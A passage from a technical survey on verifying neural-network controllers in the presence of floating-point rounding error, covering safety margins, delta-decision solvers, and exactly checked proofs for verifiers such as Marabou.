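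The margin must be larger than a proved bound on the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn against simply verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than necessary, because the solvers in existing exact verifiers don't provide one.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) applies margins to proofs that cover unlimited time. In one example, a robot that can only drive towards a wall chooses a speed low enough that it won't reach the wall before its next decision. This rule is safe in exact arithmetic, but when the robot is almost touching the wall, any error in its speed can cause a collision. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem, while braking earlier doesn't, because small errors can still push the robot forward at every step.

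They found a similar flaw in a published safety proof for a cruise controller. The proof relied on the car braking with exactly its maximum force. After correcting the rule, they verified the network with an allowance for errors in the commanded acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes for the original proof without the allowance. For two aircraft-avoidance networks, the time rose from 18.9 to 27.5 minutes and from 15.8 to 19.1 minutes. They then generated fixed-point code for each network with a rounding error below the proved limit, in one and a half to two hours per network. However, their method starts from safe control rules and an invariant that someone has already proved, so it does not replace SPACER's search.

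Delta-decisions build the margin into the solver's answers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, first rewrite a formula so that it contains only equations f = 0. They then weaken it by replacing each equation with |f| ≤ δ. For any positive δ, the solver gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
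- "δ-sat" means that the weakened formula has a solution, although the original may have none.

When both statements are true, the solver may return either result. If the formula describes a step that violates a lemma, "unsat" proves the lemma, while "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. With δ = 0.001 in the worked example, the solver must return "unsat" for every lemma x ≤ c with c between 1 and 1.99. It must return "δ-sat" if c is between 2 and 3, because a real violation exists. If c is between 1.99 and 2, it may reject a correct lemma.

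Gao and colleagues argue that a system which becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe in practice. They also prove that a solver that allows for such perturbations can always reach a decision, called a delta-decision, on bounded domains. This holds even for formulas with sines, for which the exact problem is undecidable, so the method would suit nonlinear plants. But the delta-decision problem is still NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, so large networks would remain hard to verify.

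### Checking the proof in exact arithmetic

A verifier can also search in floating-point arithmetic and output a proof for a simpler program to check exactly. For linear constraints, the proof consists of the Farkas multipliers that also produce half-space lemmas. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) writes the constraints as Av ≤ b and the multipliers as a vector y of fractions. The checker accepts the proof if no multiplier is negative, yᵀA is exactly zero and yᵀb is negative.

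For the lemma x ≤ 3/2, with the neuron active, a violation would satisfy the constraints in this table.

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 3/2 | 3/2 |
| x' − 3x/2 ≤ −1 | 1 |
| −x' ≤ −3/2 | 1 |

The weighted sum is 0 ≤ −1/4, a contradiction that proves this case. For the false lemma x ≤ 2 + 10⁻⁶, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ 0.0000005. This is not a contradiction, so an exact checker rejects the proof.

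Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each proof is a tree that records how the verifier split on neurons, with multipliers at the end of every branch. Their version multiplies the equations by these multipliers, adds them, and uses the limits on each variable to show that the sum can't be zero, so the multipliers don't have to be exact. In the example, if the network's output is a separate variable between 0 and 2, changing one multiplier from 1 to 0.999 changes the result from −0.25 to −0.2485, which still proves the case.

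They tested 113 collision-avoidance queries for which Marabou had found no violation. The checker rejected 77 of 1.46 million branches, and 97 queries passed completely. The exact solver cvc5 then proved each rejected branch in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were correct even though some of its proofs were not. Using cvc5 only on the rejected branches avoids its poor performance on whole networks.

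Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by only 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. But Isac and colleagues had switched off bounding methods that could not yet produce proofs, and the proofs did not cover preprocessing. Losing such methods can reduce performance more than producing the proofs does, and may explain why the proof-producing verifier PICID solved fewer collision-avoidance problems than NeuralSAT.

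The checker can also contain errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a newer checker for Marabou's proofs, written in a language that let its developers both run it and prove it correct.

A SPACER-style search makes thousands of queries, but only the final frame needs an exact proof. To cover the deployed controller, the proof should treat the network's rounding error as a disturbance with a proved limit. In the worked example, the lemma x ≤ 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.25, roughly a million times the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic at this scale. If the proof fails, the search can use the unproved branch to find a lemma to repair.

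Nonlinear plants are harder to verify, because the checker also needs proved bounds on functions such as sine. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, report that a standard C library once returned a sine greater than 10⁵³ when rounding upward. Their solver's proofs do not rely on such a library, but they could not check all of its "unsat" answers. Numerical algorithms can easily establish some facts about nonlinear functions that are hard to prove symbolically.
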